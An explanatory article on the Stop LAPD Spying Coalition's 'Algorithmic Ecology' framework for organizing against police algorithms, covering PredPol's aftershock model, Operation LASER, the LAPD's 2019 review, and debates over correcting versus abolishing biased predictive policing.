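# The Algorithmic Ecology: the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's framework for organizing against police algorithms

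## The two groups, PredPol and the Los Angeles campaign

The Algorithmic Ecology is a framework, with a map to fill in, for examining an algorithm together with the ideologies, institutions, operations and community impacts around it. Two activist groups, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and Free Radicals, published it on 2 March 2020 for people who organize against police technology. Their example was PredPol, software that forecast where crime would happen so that the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) could send patrols there, a practice called predictive policing. The coalition opposed predictive policing as abolitionists. Its members want to end policing and surveillance as institutions, and they think most attempts to improve either one help keep it going.

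### The coalition and Free Radicals

Hamid Khan, an immigrant from Pakistan, had been organizing in Los Angeles for decades when he began talking with friends in other movements in 2010. *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (Khan and Ugarte, 2023) traces the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition to those conversations and to a shared worry that counterterrorism methods were moving into ordinary police work. The group formed in 2011 to fight Suspicious Activity Reporting. Under this program, local police open secret intelligence files on people for acts as harmless as taking photographs in public, according to the coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD’s use of data to criminalize communities*.

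Before going public, members spent six to eight months talking with unhoused people, day labourers, undocumented immigrants and others about what it is like to be watched. They worked from the offices of the Los Angeles Community Action Network, an older anti-poverty group in Skid Row, a poor district of downtown Los Angeles with a large unhoused population and a very heavy police presence. Their first town hall there, in 2012, drew more than 250 people, Khan recalls in *Dismantling the ecosystem of surveillance*, a London School of Economics article. He also says the coalition never sought accountability or transparency: "we are here to dismantle." The coalition does not look to courts or ordinances for remedies, but it does go to court to obtain documents, and public records became its main source on how the LAPD used data.

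Alexis Takahashi, an organizer with Free Radicals, told Oulmane in *Exposing Algorithmic Ecologies* that a group of "disillusioned science students" started it right out of school to connect their activism with their training. They studied the politics of science and technology, then began to publish what they learned, and met the coalition through that work. The two groups made a pair of zines (small self-published booklets) against PredPol and handed them out in front of LAPD headquarters and at zine fairs. They explain in Broken Pencil's *cut along the black lines* that the framework grew out of this joint work.

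The coalition might have wanted people with a science background to help it understand PredPol's algorithm, which the developers had published. Khan describes an algorithm to Skid Row audiences as a milkshake machine: "you throw things in, and it spits out something else."

### How PredPol chose its boxes

Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), led the academics who developed PredPol with the LAPD, and its creators then set up a company to sell it. The department first used the software in its Foothill area in 2011. PredPol used only the type, place and time of each reported crime, and held no information about named individuals. According to Architecture of Surveillance, an online guide to police technology, the LAPD automatically sent the crime data to the company every two hours. The guide adds that the reports came from police and from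 calls for service, and could be wholly unsubstantiated.

It divided the city into squares of 150 metres (about 500 feet) a side, roughly a city block in Foothill, and gave each one a score. The scoring rule comes from seismology, where an "epidemic-type aftershock sequence" model describes how one earthquake raises the chance of others soon after. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give it in this form, where the sum runs over every past crime *i* in the box:

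λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in box *n* at time *t*, and serves as the box's score.
- μₙ is the background rate of box *n*, which the software estimates from a year of records and treats as constant.
- tᵢ is the time of past crime *i* in that box.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off.
- ω governs how fast the effect fades. The average delay before a follow-on crime is 1/ω.

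An example with invented numbers shows how the background rate and recent crimes together determine a box's rank. Let θ be 0.3 and ω be 0.2 per day, so that each crime adds 0.06 to the rate when it happens, an increase that then fades. Box A has a background rate of 0.05 crimes a day and had burglaries one day ago and six days ago. These add 0.06 × e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.049 and 0.06 × e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.018, which brings its score to about 0.117. Box B has had no crime for a month, so its score is its background rate of 0.10, and Box A ranks higher today. If neither box has a crime in the next five days, A's score drops to about 0.075 and B ranks higher.

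The software estimated μ, θ and ω from the records, starting from a guess. It calculated the probability that each recorded crime belonged to the background rather than following from an earlier crime. For a new crime in Box A today, the probability of being background would be 0.05/0.117, or 43%. The software then revised the three values to fit these probabilities, and repeated both steps until the values settled. In the trial that Mohler and colleagues describe, it did this at four every morning. At roll call, officers received a printed map of the 20 highest-scoring boxes in their division and were told to "get in the box" whenever they had time.

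Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that the model omits police intervention. Its only evidence of crime is police records, a point critics later built on. The boxes also moved less than one would expect from real-time forecasting. In the LAPD's Southwest division, 97% of one day's boxes reappeared the next day and 62% were still there a month later, so the background rate must have mostly determined the ranking.

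Some of the same researchers also developed a reaction-diffusion model, which is easy to confuse with this one. It simulates offenders wandering over a grid where each point has an attractiveness value. A crime makes its own point and the neighbouring ones more attractive, which leads to further crimes and creates a hotspot. As the grid gets finer, the simulation turns into a pair of differential equations, one for attractiveness and one for the density of offenders. In *Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing*, Goodson and Hoyer-Leitzel (2021) criticize such models for relying on broken windows theory, the idea that a neighbourhood which tolerates petty disorder will get serious crime. They also object that police officers in these models only deter crime.

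The LAPD used the aftershock model in the field. Mohler and colleagues say they build on the reaction-diffusion work, but they tested the aftershock equation given above. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) treats their trial as a test of PredPol. The company may have changed details afterwards, since the review mentions ten years of crime data and the trial used one. Still, the objection about broken windows applies more to PredPol's theoretical background than to the software that ranked the boxes.

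A trial in three LAPD divisions between 2011 and 2013 tested whether the ranking helped. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers got the algorithm's boxes or a crime analyst's. In the Southwest division, on days when officers did not see the algorithm's boxes, those boxes contained 4.7% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's boxes and about 1% for boxes placed at random. Mohler and colleagues attribute an average 7.4% reduction in crime to patrols that followed the algorithm, and found no significant effect for the analyst's boxes. The algorithm did better than the analysts, but more than 95% of the crimes in the Southwest comparison still happened outside its boxes, and the research team included PredPol's founders and an LAPD officer.

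The Office of the Inspector General reviewed routine use years later and could not confirm any effect. By then the LAPD used PredPol only for vehicle theft and theft from vehicles. Two systems for logging patrol time in the boxes gave very different totals. For Devonshire, an area in the San Fernando Valley, one recorded 3,877 hours over a year and the other 901. In January 2019 officers made 24,247 visits totaling 1,293 hours, or about three minutes each, and the most-visited box contained a police facility.

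### Operation LASER

PredPol was one of two programmes the coalition fought as data-driven policing, its wider term for mining mass data to decide which people and places to police. The other was Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), which the LAPD started in 2011 with federal money and had extended to 16 of its 21 areas by 2018. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, with "violent repeat offenders and gang members" as the tumours.

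Unlike PredPol, LASER scored people. Analysts picked names from arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after street stops, then ran them through software from the data-mining company Palantir. Under the 2017 rules, a person got five points for gang membership, five for being on parole or probation, five for each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years, five for each incident involving a gun, and one for each "quality police contact". The 12 highest scorers in an area went onto a list of "Chronic Offenders", and officers received a bulletin with each one's photograph, address and vehicles. The bulletin carried a warning that it was not by itself grounds to detain anyone. But The Intercept (2018) reported that officers also sent letters to people on the list and knocked on their doors, and that nobody told them if they came off it. "If they don't get stopped, they stop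 being on the list," the LAPD deputy chief Dennis Kato told the outlet, conceding that the system was not ideal.

LASER also had zones for extra patrols, which police staff selected without an algorithm. The Office of the Inspector General found that violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4% outside them, and that cars parked at police buildings accounted for as much as a third of the recorded patrol time. It also found that, although police Areas chose names for LASER's lists of people inconsistently and without central oversight, most people listed had little or no contact with police. The records seldom tied an arrest to the programme. The data are too poor to show that LASER was harmless, but they also do not support the claim that police constantly pursued the people listed.

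### From the 2018 report to April 2020

The coalition set out its case in *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, a May 2018 report on both programmes. The title refers to the conditions that precede a police shooting. Khan gives the example of Grechario Mack, who died in a shopping mall. Khan says that the mall was a LASER zone and that officers therefore arrived expecting a high-threat area, but he cites no record of what they had been told. The report does not ask for policy reform or for more "transparency" or "oversight", according to Community Resource Hub's 2018 summary, which has the same title.

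The report's strongest material was the LAPD's own paperwork, including the checklist for handling Chronic Offenders, which the coalition obtained under California's public records law after suing the department that February. The report also included focus groups and a survey of 300 residents, in which 76% said police never stopped them and 2%, or six people, said police stopped them at least 11 times a week. The survey is consistent with the claim that most stops fall on a small group, but it is too small to establish that claim.

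The coalition rejects oversight as a goal, but it had asked the inspector general for an audit, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. In July 2018 it spoke at a special meeting of the Police Commission, the civilian board over the LAPD, and in August the commission ordered the review. That same month the department stopped issuing its Chronic Offender lists, but the public learned of this only when the review came out in March 2019.

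LASER ended on 10 April 2019, a day after commissioners questioned the department's leaders about the findings. "It was inconsistent. We're pulling back," a spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). The coalition welcomed the decision, but its member Jamie Garcia said "the fight is not over." PredPol remained in use. Chief Michel Moore defended the data programmes to the commission, crediting them with the lowest crime rates in years and saying that the algorithms did not use race. In October 2019 the coalition got 450 academics to back a letter rejecting PredPol's approach. It also demanded that the commission annul a 15 October vote that, in the coalition's view, legitimized the software.

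The Algorithmic Ecology appeared the following March. In a memo on 15 April 2020, the LAPD ended its use of PredPol immediately. It attributed the decision to financial constraints, since the pandemic had frozen new contracts and the mayor had told departments to cut spending. Moore spoke of projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Khan did not accept this explanation and told BuzzFeed News, "This was clearly the community rising up."

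Thirteen months earlier, the inspector general had recorded that the LAPD was getting PredPol for free, which seems to conflict with the department's account. But the memo's mention of new contracts suggests that the department would soon have to pay, in which case Moore's reason may well be true. It would explain the timing better than the choice of what to cut. PredPol was easy to give up by then because the department could not show that it worked, and the coalition's pressure had helped bring about the review that exposed this. So the campaign probably deserves a good share of the credit, though not the sole credit that Khan claimed for it. The framework itself deserves hardly any, because it had been out for only six weeks, and the records requests, the report, the hearings and the academics' letter all came before it.

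According to the coalition, the LAPD announced a successor to PredPol in the same month that PredPol ended. The new programme, Data-Driven Community-Focused Policing, combined data-mining with "community policing". Shakeer Rahman, a member of the coalition, told LSE that groups fighting a single programme should expect the police to agree to drop it, then return with one "designed to be more durable".

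## What the map contains and how to draw one

To draw a map, a group picks an algorithm and fills in the four layers around it. In Broken Pencil, the two groups list their guiding questions: who created the algorithm, who wrote the code, who benefits, what human logics it uses and what ideologies it upholds. These mostly concern institutions and ideologies. For the other two layers, a group can borrow what coalition members asked about the LAPD's predictive policing programme. Khan recalls in the Khan and Ugarte interview that they wanted to know where the money came from, how the programme was staffed, how it affected the community and who else worked with the police.

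| Layer | What to ask | What can answer it | What organizers can target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community impacts | Whom does the algorithm affect, and how? | Street interviews, surveys, maps of patrols and stops | A particular harm, such as stops or evictions in one area |
| Operations | How do police use it each day, and with what staff? | Patrol maps, mission sheets, logs, emails | A data feed, a patrol order, a contract |
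| Institutions | Who created it, wrote the code, paid for it and benefits? | Grant applications, investment records, contracts | A university, an investor, a business group, a city body |
| Ideologies | What logics does it use, and what beliefs does it uphold? | Marketing, developers' statements, the model's assumptions | The claim that makes the software acceptable to the public |

The PredPol example below is based on the groups' other writings, interviews with them, and outside research, so its entries may differ from those in the 2020 diagram.

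### Community impacts: the ring around Skid Row

The coalition's best-known entry for this layer came from research into the LAPD's killing of Charley "Africa" Kuenang, a Skid Row resident. Members wanted to know whether predictive hotspots had played a part, according to Black Agenda Report's *Automating Banishment* (2022), the introduction to a coalition report on policing and land. They plotted PredPol's boxes for Central Division, which includes downtown, on a density map that shows where boxes fall most often.

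The boxes on the map clustered around the edges of Skid Row rather than inside it. In Science for the People's *Resisting Technological Imperialism from Los Angeles to Palestine*, the coalition calls them a "digital fence" that in effect quarantined Skid Row while the city rapidly developed downtown. It says this research led to the Algorithmic Ecology.

According to LSE, the coalition connected the ring to displacement through the software's dependence on crime reports. Members reasoned that the reports behind these boxes came from new residents, real-estate developers and property owners around the edges of Skid Row. They concluded that the map reflected the development, gentrification and displacement already under way there. This gave them new things to investigate, including the private groups through which businesses coordinate security and the city prosecutor who handles evictions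 for "nuisance".

PredPol's own defence supports part of this reasoning. Its chief executive, Brian Macdonald, told KQED that the software never used arrest data or drug crimes, only crimes with "a clear victim" such as vehicle theft. If so, people who reported stolen property had a large influence on where the boxes went.

But the ring could also have formed without any influence from developers, because a district where many people have neither a home nor a car will produce few reports of the property crimes that PredPol counted. In that case, the boxes would still have sent patrols to the edge of Skid Row, but the ring would mainly reflect the locations of parked cars and locked buildings. To show that those patrols displaced anyone, the coalition would need records of stops, citations and evictions near the boxes, ideally from before and after the software arrived.

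The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had begun work of this kind in *Visualizing Predictive Policing in Los Angeles* (2017), an unfinished draft. It used public crime data to recalculate PredPol's likely boxes for 2012 to 2015, taking the top 12 in each division each day. The Coalition planned to measure how far each arrest and citation in 2015 was from the nearest box, separately by race, and to compare the boxes with census data. It hypothesized that boxes fall disproportionately on communities of colour next to commercial areas, which is close to the later finding about Skid Row. The draft gives no figures for either test. It also notes that nobody outside the LAPD knew how the real grid lay over the city, and that a different grid could move the hotspots.

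The Center for Health Journalism's *A new look at the intersection of predictive policing, poverty and stress* describes a different pattern, naming Skid Row itself as a place that the data turned into a hotspot. But the article is about whole districts, and a district can count as a hotspot even when the individual boxes sit along its edges.

Benbouzid (2016), in *Who Benefits from the Crime?*, starts from the same fact about crime reports but makes nearly the opposite complaint. People who distrust the police, or expect nothing from them, report fewer crimes, so the software sends patrols to those who do report. Benbouzid considers it unjust that the rest go without protection. This fits Skid Row poorly, since many police were there anyway, but it could well be true of other poor neighbourhoods. The community layer would include different people under each reading, and a hotspot map cannot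 show which reading is correct.

### Operations: what officers and managers did with the boxes

Most of this layer consists of police documents. The coalition's report on policing and land draws on hundreds of LAPD records, including mission sheets, patrol maps and crime analysis reports (Western Regional Advocacy Project, 2021). Architecture of Surveillance reproduces a sheet that PredPol's software issued to Central Division for 26 April 2016, which shows hotspots as red boxes on a street map.

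The software also tracked the officers. Benbouzid describes how it used GPS data from patrol cars to colour each box red until a car passed through, blue after a first visit, and green once officers had spent enough time there. He thinks police managers cared less about forecasting crime than about having a simple way to direct and check patrols. Macdonald similarly told KQED that prediction was "only a small part of what we do."

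If managers bought PredPol to supervise patrols, proof that it forecasts badly may not persuade them to drop it. But in Los Angeles, the inspector general found the records of patrol time unreliable, so the software did not serve that purpose well either. A campaign could challenge the patrol instructions and the logs as well as the forecasts.

### Institutions: the university, the investors and the property owners

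Architecture of Surveillance names four academics behind PredPol besides Brantingham: Andrea Bertozzi (also of UCLA), George Mohler (Santa Clara University), Martin Short (Georgia Tech) and George Tita (University of California, Irvine). The 2015 field trial paper by Mohler and colleagues lists contact addresses at the LAPD and Kent Police in England as well as at universities. So a mapmaker can establish the link between police and researchers from a published paper, without a leak or lawsuit.

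The company grew out of a 2010 proposal by two entrepreneurs, Caleb Baskin and Ryan Coonerty, that Mohler and Brantingham turn their research into a business. Benbouzid reports that a few private investors put in $1.3 million in 2012 and a round of venture capital raised $2.4 million in 2014. Both researchers held shares. Benbouzid argues that this tied them to investors who wanted quick returns, and that it discouraged them from publicly discussing the method's weaknesses.

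Accounts of who supplied the money differ. Criminal Legal News says that the electronics company Plantronics invested $3.7 million between 2012 and 2014, and that over $1.7 million in National Science Foundation grants supported the software. The two funding rounds Benbouzid reports also total $3.7 million, so the sources probably agree on the total, and Criminal Legal News credits all of it to one investor. Architecture of Surveillance calls UCLA the "lead investor". The firmest evidence of UCLA's involvement is a set of records the coalition obtained from the university. According to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2021), they show that the UCLA Foundation bought a stake in PredPol. The coalition concludes that the university "profits off of PredPol's harm." Owning shares gives the foundation an interest in the company's success, but does not show that the foundation ever made money from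 them.

Some police departments that bought PredPol also advertised it. *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops* (Wang, 2017) describes 50% discounts for departments that agreed to be "showcase cities" for three years and to supply testimonials. Alhambra, a small city near Los Angeles, paid $27,500 in 2012 under a contract that required its officials to recommend the product and introduce it to other agencies. Organizers elsewhere who read police praise for PredPol therefore have reason to ask for the contract.

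The least obvious entry is the business improvement district, a private body that runs security and other services in a commercial area. *Los Angeles, CA* (Jonathan, 2023), a post for the Western Regional Advocacy Project, reprints the coalition's account of these districts. Los Angeles has had them since 1994 and now has around 40. In most, the members are property owners, who pay a levy and sometimes pass it on to their tenants. Many districts hire guards.

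According to the same account, the districts regularly received PredPol's lists of hotspots. The LAPD also labelled some of Operation LASER's target locations around Skid Row "BID Anchor Points", after the districts' initials. Emails show that the head of the Chinatown district sent a prosecutor and an LAPD officer photographs of an unhoused man, and that the officer replied the next day that police had identified him by facial recognition. This supports the coalition's view that property owners could direct police attention to particular people, though the case did not involve PredPol.

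Each of these institutions is open to a different kind of pressure. University staff and students can object to a colleague's research, as 68 UCLA professors and graduate students did in a 2019 letter to the LAPD. Getting evidence can be slow, however. In July 2020, the coalition asked the LAPD for its emails with Brantingham. The department found more than 1,690 records but refused to release any, saying a review would take too long, and the coalition sued.

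### Ideologies: the claim to be science

PredPol's public image relied on the authority of science. Wang recounts that Zach Friend, a police analyst in Santa Cruz who later lobbied for the company, said the software sounded like fiction but was "more like science fact." Brantingham compared offenders to foragers whose movements follow patterns. Wang argues that this language treats crime as a natural event, like an earthquake, even though lawmakers decide what counts as a crime and police decide where to look for it. The coalition writes of a "veneer of science and objectivity" in Black Agenda Report, and Khan says the technology lets police claim that "computers are not racist."

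Benbouzid tested part of this claim by asking David Marsan, the French seismologist whose work on aftershocks had influenced PredPol, to try his own algorithm on burglaries in Chicago. In Marsan's best model, earlier burglaries triggering later ones accounted for only 1.7% of future events, and he doubted that such models could beat a simple map of past crime. Marsan did not have PredPol's code, so his result is stronger evidence against the earthquake analogy than against the product. The result is also compatible with the software's win in the Los Angeles trial, because a carefully calculated long-run average could beat an analyst even if aftershocks contributed nothing.

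The coalition's deeper entries are much harder to test. In its report on land, the coalition says that data-driven policing serves conquest and lists five purposes: banishment, containment, blight, extraction and elimination. Blight here means neglecting an area to keep racial and class hierarchies in place. If PredPol had put its hotspots inside Skid Row, that would look like banishment. The actual ring of hotspots around Skid Row looks like containment, and an absence of hotspots could be read as blight. A theory that fits all three maps gains no support from any one of them, though the history of policing in Los Angeles may still support it.

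### Why "ecology"

The groups hold that an algorithm's surroundings exist before the algorithm does. In Broken Pencil, they describe surveillance systems as "rooted in a living context even before they are used." Khan makes the same point about licence plate readers in the Khan and Ugarte interview: "the landscape, the ecology, already exists with the intent to cause harm." On this view, a city that removes one programme leaves in place the conditions that produced it.

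PredPol fits this description fairly well. Property owners in Los Angeles had organized their districts 17 years before the LAPD first tried the software. Much else stayed the same when the department switched to a successor. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argues that the successor could not exist without the LAPD's existing surveillance equipment, and points out that Operation LASER had relied on cameras, licence plate readers and crime databases. The coalition told Science for the People that Brantingham was still working regularly with the LAPD in 2021. Police records that the coalition requested in 2022 list a supermarket in East Hollywood as a "Neighborhood Engagement Area", another kind of zone for police attention.

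The company adapted too, renaming itself Geolitica and changing its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing", as the coalition recounts in the LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*. All this is good evidence that PredPol's surroundings outlived it in Los Angeles, but the change of name doesn't show whether the new programme does as much harm as the old one.

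### What a line on the map can show

A line between two names on the map shows that they are connected, but not how strongly or in which direction influence runs. For example, the business districts received PredPol's lists, so information went from the software to the property owners. The coalition's argument about displacement depends on influence in the other direction, from the owners' crime reports to the boxes. That is plausible, but to establish it someone would have to count how many of the reports came from owners and how many from residents, shop workers or visitors.

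The mapmaker also decides who belongs on the map. The coalition's list of institutions includes developers, advocacy nonprofits, academics and the US military. A downtown resident whose car has been broken into three times might draw a map with theft victims at the centre and patrols as a service to them. The question about who benefits could lead a group to include such people, but a group that wants to abolish policing will probably name developers. The guiding questions also set no limit on how far to follow connections. In his interview with LSE, Rahman follows them as far as US military operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and someone who kept going could link PredPol to almost any large institution in California.

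The groups would probably reply that they never meant to measure anything. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition presents the framework as a tool for "mapping the need to organize" against the whole ecosystem around police algorithms, so it assumes the need exists. Oulmane calls it a visual storytelling tool and a landscape analysis, meant to demystify algorithms. Khan says that mapping the relationships gives people "aha-moments", after which they start asking about power instead of talking only about gadgets. A map can prompt those questions without quantifying each relationship. It can also lead a group to an institution it had overlooked, as the ring around Skid Row led the coalition to the business districts.

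This is a fair defence of the map as a teaching aid, but the defence works less well for choosing targets. A small group needs to know which connection would matter most if it were cut. The UCLA Foundation could have sold its shares without changing any patrols, while the inspector general's review damaged the case for PredPol within months. The coalition also says that the hotspots helped push people out of downtown. To support this causal claim, it needs the records of stops and evictions, however useful the map was for deciding where to look.

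## Why the authors reject fixing bias

Most public criticism of predictive policing concerns bias, meaning that the software sends police to some racial groups much more than to others. The usual remedy is to fix the bias by changing an algorithm's data, design or outputs so that it treats groups more equally while keeping its purpose. The coalition rejects this remedy even when it does make treatment more equal.

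### The case for repair

Police will choose places to patrol with or without software. When an officer or analyst chooses, prejudice can shape the decision and leave little trace. Researchers can count an algorithm's choices, compare them across groups, and test a corrected version on old data before police use it. People in poor neighbourhoods also suffer a lot of crime, and many want police who come when they call. Reformers can reduce the harm to them now, without first building a society that doesn't need police.

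Developers and researchers have tried to fix bias in several ways. In The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), Robert Cheetham, who created PredPol's competitor HunchLab, said his company evened out the number of predictions each neighbourhood received. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) describes a method that reduces the influence of variables closely associated with race, while trying to preserve accuracy. Other researchers have worked on the crime records because of the feedback loop.

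### How a feedback loop works

A feedback loop arises when predictions direct patrols and the crimes those patrols find shape later predictions. Suppose two neighbourhoods, A and B, have the same amount of crime. In each, residents report four crimes a week, and a patrol would find three more. By chance, the records start with 21 crimes in A and 20 in B. The software sends the only patrol to whichever neighbourhood has more recorded crimes.

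After a week, A has 28 recorded crimes and B has 24, so the patrol returns to A. After ten weeks, the totals are 91 and 60, and A appears to have about 50% more crime than B. If residents reported nothing, the totals would be 51 and 20, so their reports weaken the loop but do not stop it.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur, and finds the same limit on what residents' reports can do. It also shows how to change the inputs so that the software learns the true crime rate. In the example above, leaving out the patrol's own discoveries would keep the records nearly level, at 61 and 60. But the patrol would still go to A every week, because A would still rank first. When software sends police only to the top-ranked areas, as PredPol did, accurate records do not guarantee even patrols.

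The best-known demonstration came in 2016, when Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about equal, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. Macdonald, PredPol's chief executive, told The Markup that the company advised clients against predicting drug crimes. Four police agencies predicted them anyway. The feedback loop was probably weaker in Los Angeles, where PredPol's data on vehicle crime came mostly from victims' reports.

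### A fairness penalty for PredPol's model

Mohler, Raje and colleagues proposed a correction to the patrols themselves in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (2018). Two of the five authors, Mohler and Brantingham, sat on PredPol's board. They took the aftershock model and let each box's background rate depend partly on the racial make-up of its residents. Normally, the software chooses the values that best fit the recorded crimes. The new version also subtracts a penalty for unequal patrols, so it maximizes

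L − χF, where F = Σ (pₘ − pₘ′)²

- L is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the records.
- pₘ is the amount of patrol per member of racial group *m*. It equals the average number of members living in the day's hotspots, divided by the group's population in the city.
- F adds up the squared differences between every pair of groups, and is zero when all groups receive equal patrol per person.
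- χ sets how much weight fairness gets. At zero, there is no penalty.

The researchers fitted both versions to crimes in Indianapolis in 2012, then used them to choose 50 hotspots a day for 2013. Without the penalty, Hispanic residents received two to four times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The penalty made patrol per person nearly equal across the three groups for robbery and vehicle theft. For aggravated assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20–35% more than white residents.

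The correction made the predictions less accurate. On an index where randomly chosen boxes score 1, the original version scored 30% to 250% higher than the corrected one. The corrected version still scored between 6 and just over 15, while human analysts in the Los Angeles trial had scored below 3. But those analysts worked in a different city with smaller boxes, so it is unclear whether the corrected version would have outscored analysts in Indianapolis.

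PredPol did not adopt the correction. Macdonald told The Markup that it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates." Mohler, Raje and colleagues had raised the same problem. The correction removes a distortion if the records reflect biased arrests, but it takes police away from people who need them if the records reflect more victims. The researchers left others to determine which applies in a given city.

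More important to abolitionists, the formula depends only on differences between groups. F would be zero if police patrolled everyone as heavily as they patrol Hispanic residents, or if they patrolled nobody. The corrected software still picks 50 hotspots a day, so it redistributes patrols without reducing them.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

PredPol's founders also looked for bias in arrests. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compares arrests in the LAPD's three-division field trial on days when police used the algorithm's predictions with arrests on days when they used analysts' predictions. In the Southwest division, which had 117 days of each kind, police arrested 1,887 Black, 843 Latino and 110 white people on analyst days, and 1,818, 811 and 73 on algorithm days. Across the three divisions, the racial mix of arrests did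 not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70).

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, from 33 to 61 in Foothill, from 34 to 57 in North Hollywood and from 102 to 208 in Southwest. The algorithm's boxes also contained more reported crime. Arrests per crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill and did not change significantly in the other two divisions. Total arrests did not rise significantly in any division, so the software seems to have moved arrests into its boxes without increasing the total.

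In the Southwest boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of white people stayed at six. Across all three divisions' boxes, the change in racial mix was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), but so few white people were arrested that the test could have missed a moderate change.

The trial is fairly good evidence that the algorithm did not make the racial mix of arrests worse than the analysts' maps did, but it cannot show that either was fair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests themselves were biased and lacked data on stops and searches.

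### The leaked predictions

Journalists at The Markup (2021) and the technology site Gizmodo conducted the largest study of PredPol's actual output. They followed a link on the LAPD's website to an unprotected server holding 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. They kept only US police agencies with at least six months of data, which left 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies between February 2018 and January 2021. They matched each prediction to a census block group, an area of about 600 to 3,000 people, and compared residents' race and income in the most and least targeted areas.

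In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in block groups that received fewer predictions than the median or none at all. This was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and Latino residents in seven. In 27 jurisdictions, low-income households were over-represented in the most targeted areas. The reporters also found that in nearly 66% of the 131 block groups they examined with stable populations, predictions clustered on the blocks with the most Black or Latino residents.

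Macdonald said the software only reflected reported crime. The reporters had no independent measure of crime to test this, but they cited federal surveys in which white victims of violent crime were less likely to go to the police than Black or Latino victims. People earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. These findings count against Benbouzid's view that distrust of the police keeps poor neighbourhoods out of the predictions.

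But such a gap is too small to explain the widest disparities. In Elgin, near Chicago, PredPol made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for one low-income housing complex and 154 for a mostly white area four miles away. Most of that difference probably came from levels of crime, police attention, or both.

It is also unclear how much the predictions affected policing. In the eleven departments that supplied arrest records, the arrest rate in a predicted area was the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day. Officials in Plainfield, New Jersey, later said they had never used the system to direct patrols, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023). If police were already concentrating on these neighbourhoods, a fairer PredPol would have changed little for the people living there. That supports the coalition's case against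 fixing bias, but it weakens the claim that PredPol itself did much harm.

### The coalition's argument

The coalition's objection doesn't depend on how large the disparities are. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The harm lies in the policing that an algorithm serves. Rahman (2022), in *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform*, compares data tools to water hoses and dogs, which few people thought of as harmful until police used them against the Black freedom movement in the 1960s.
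2. A fairer algorithm still serves that policing. In Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *The Ghosts of White Supremacy in AI Reform*, the group objects to researchers who "calibrate the precise toll of police technologies", as though some amount of racial harm were acceptable.
3. Repair lends police legitimacy and makes their tools harder to remove.
4. So organizers should try to end these programmes and the policing behind them, and should oppose efforts to repair them.

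The coalition supports the third premise, which is about politics, with its account of "surveillance bureaucracy", its name for the oversight, transparency and audit procedures that it says legitimize police surveillance. Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *FUCK THE POLICE, TRUST THE PEOPLE* (2020) uses New York City's POST Act as an example. Under this law, the police department writes its own policies on surveillance tools and assessments of their impact. The public has 45 days to comment, and the police must "consider" the comments but need not change anything. In the coalition's view, the department can then claim public approval for a process it controlled.

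The same statement calls for bans on police surveillance of faces, movement and association, among other things. So the coalition is willing to use laws that ban surveillance, but opposes laws that allow it under certain conditions.

### What replaced PredPol

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's main evidence is the language that the LAPD and PredPol adopted after the coalition's victory. When the LAPD dropped PredPol, it announced a successor programme, Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, which it said would use data to "measure results, improve efficiency, and provide overall accountability." PredPol, renamed Geolitica, promised to make public safety teams "more transparent, accountable, and effective." The coalition argues that the data, the processing and the resulting policing stayed the same, and that the new language made them harder to fight.

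These changes show that police and vendors can adopt the language of reform, but not that every reform fails. PredPol is an awkward test of the third premise because the company never repaired its algorithm. The LAPD also introduced a successor even though the coalition had campaigned for abolition, so if the successor counts against reform, it should count against the coalition's approach too.

Renaming the product did not secure its future either. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over some of Geolitica's algorithms in 2023 but told The Markup that it had not bought any of the crime prediction technology. But it was already in the crime prediction business, having owned HunchLab since 2018.

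### The charges against reformers

The coalition also accuses particular reformers of helping police rebrand. In an essay for the LPE Project, the coalition quotes emails from Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies predictive policing. A month after Operation LASER ended, Ferguson suggested to an LAPD deputy chief that "predictive policing 2.0" should "pivot to a more police accountability focus." He also asked a product manager at a software vendor about a new product for police accountability. He wrote that it could work the same way as the existing one, "but it would be just pitched differently."

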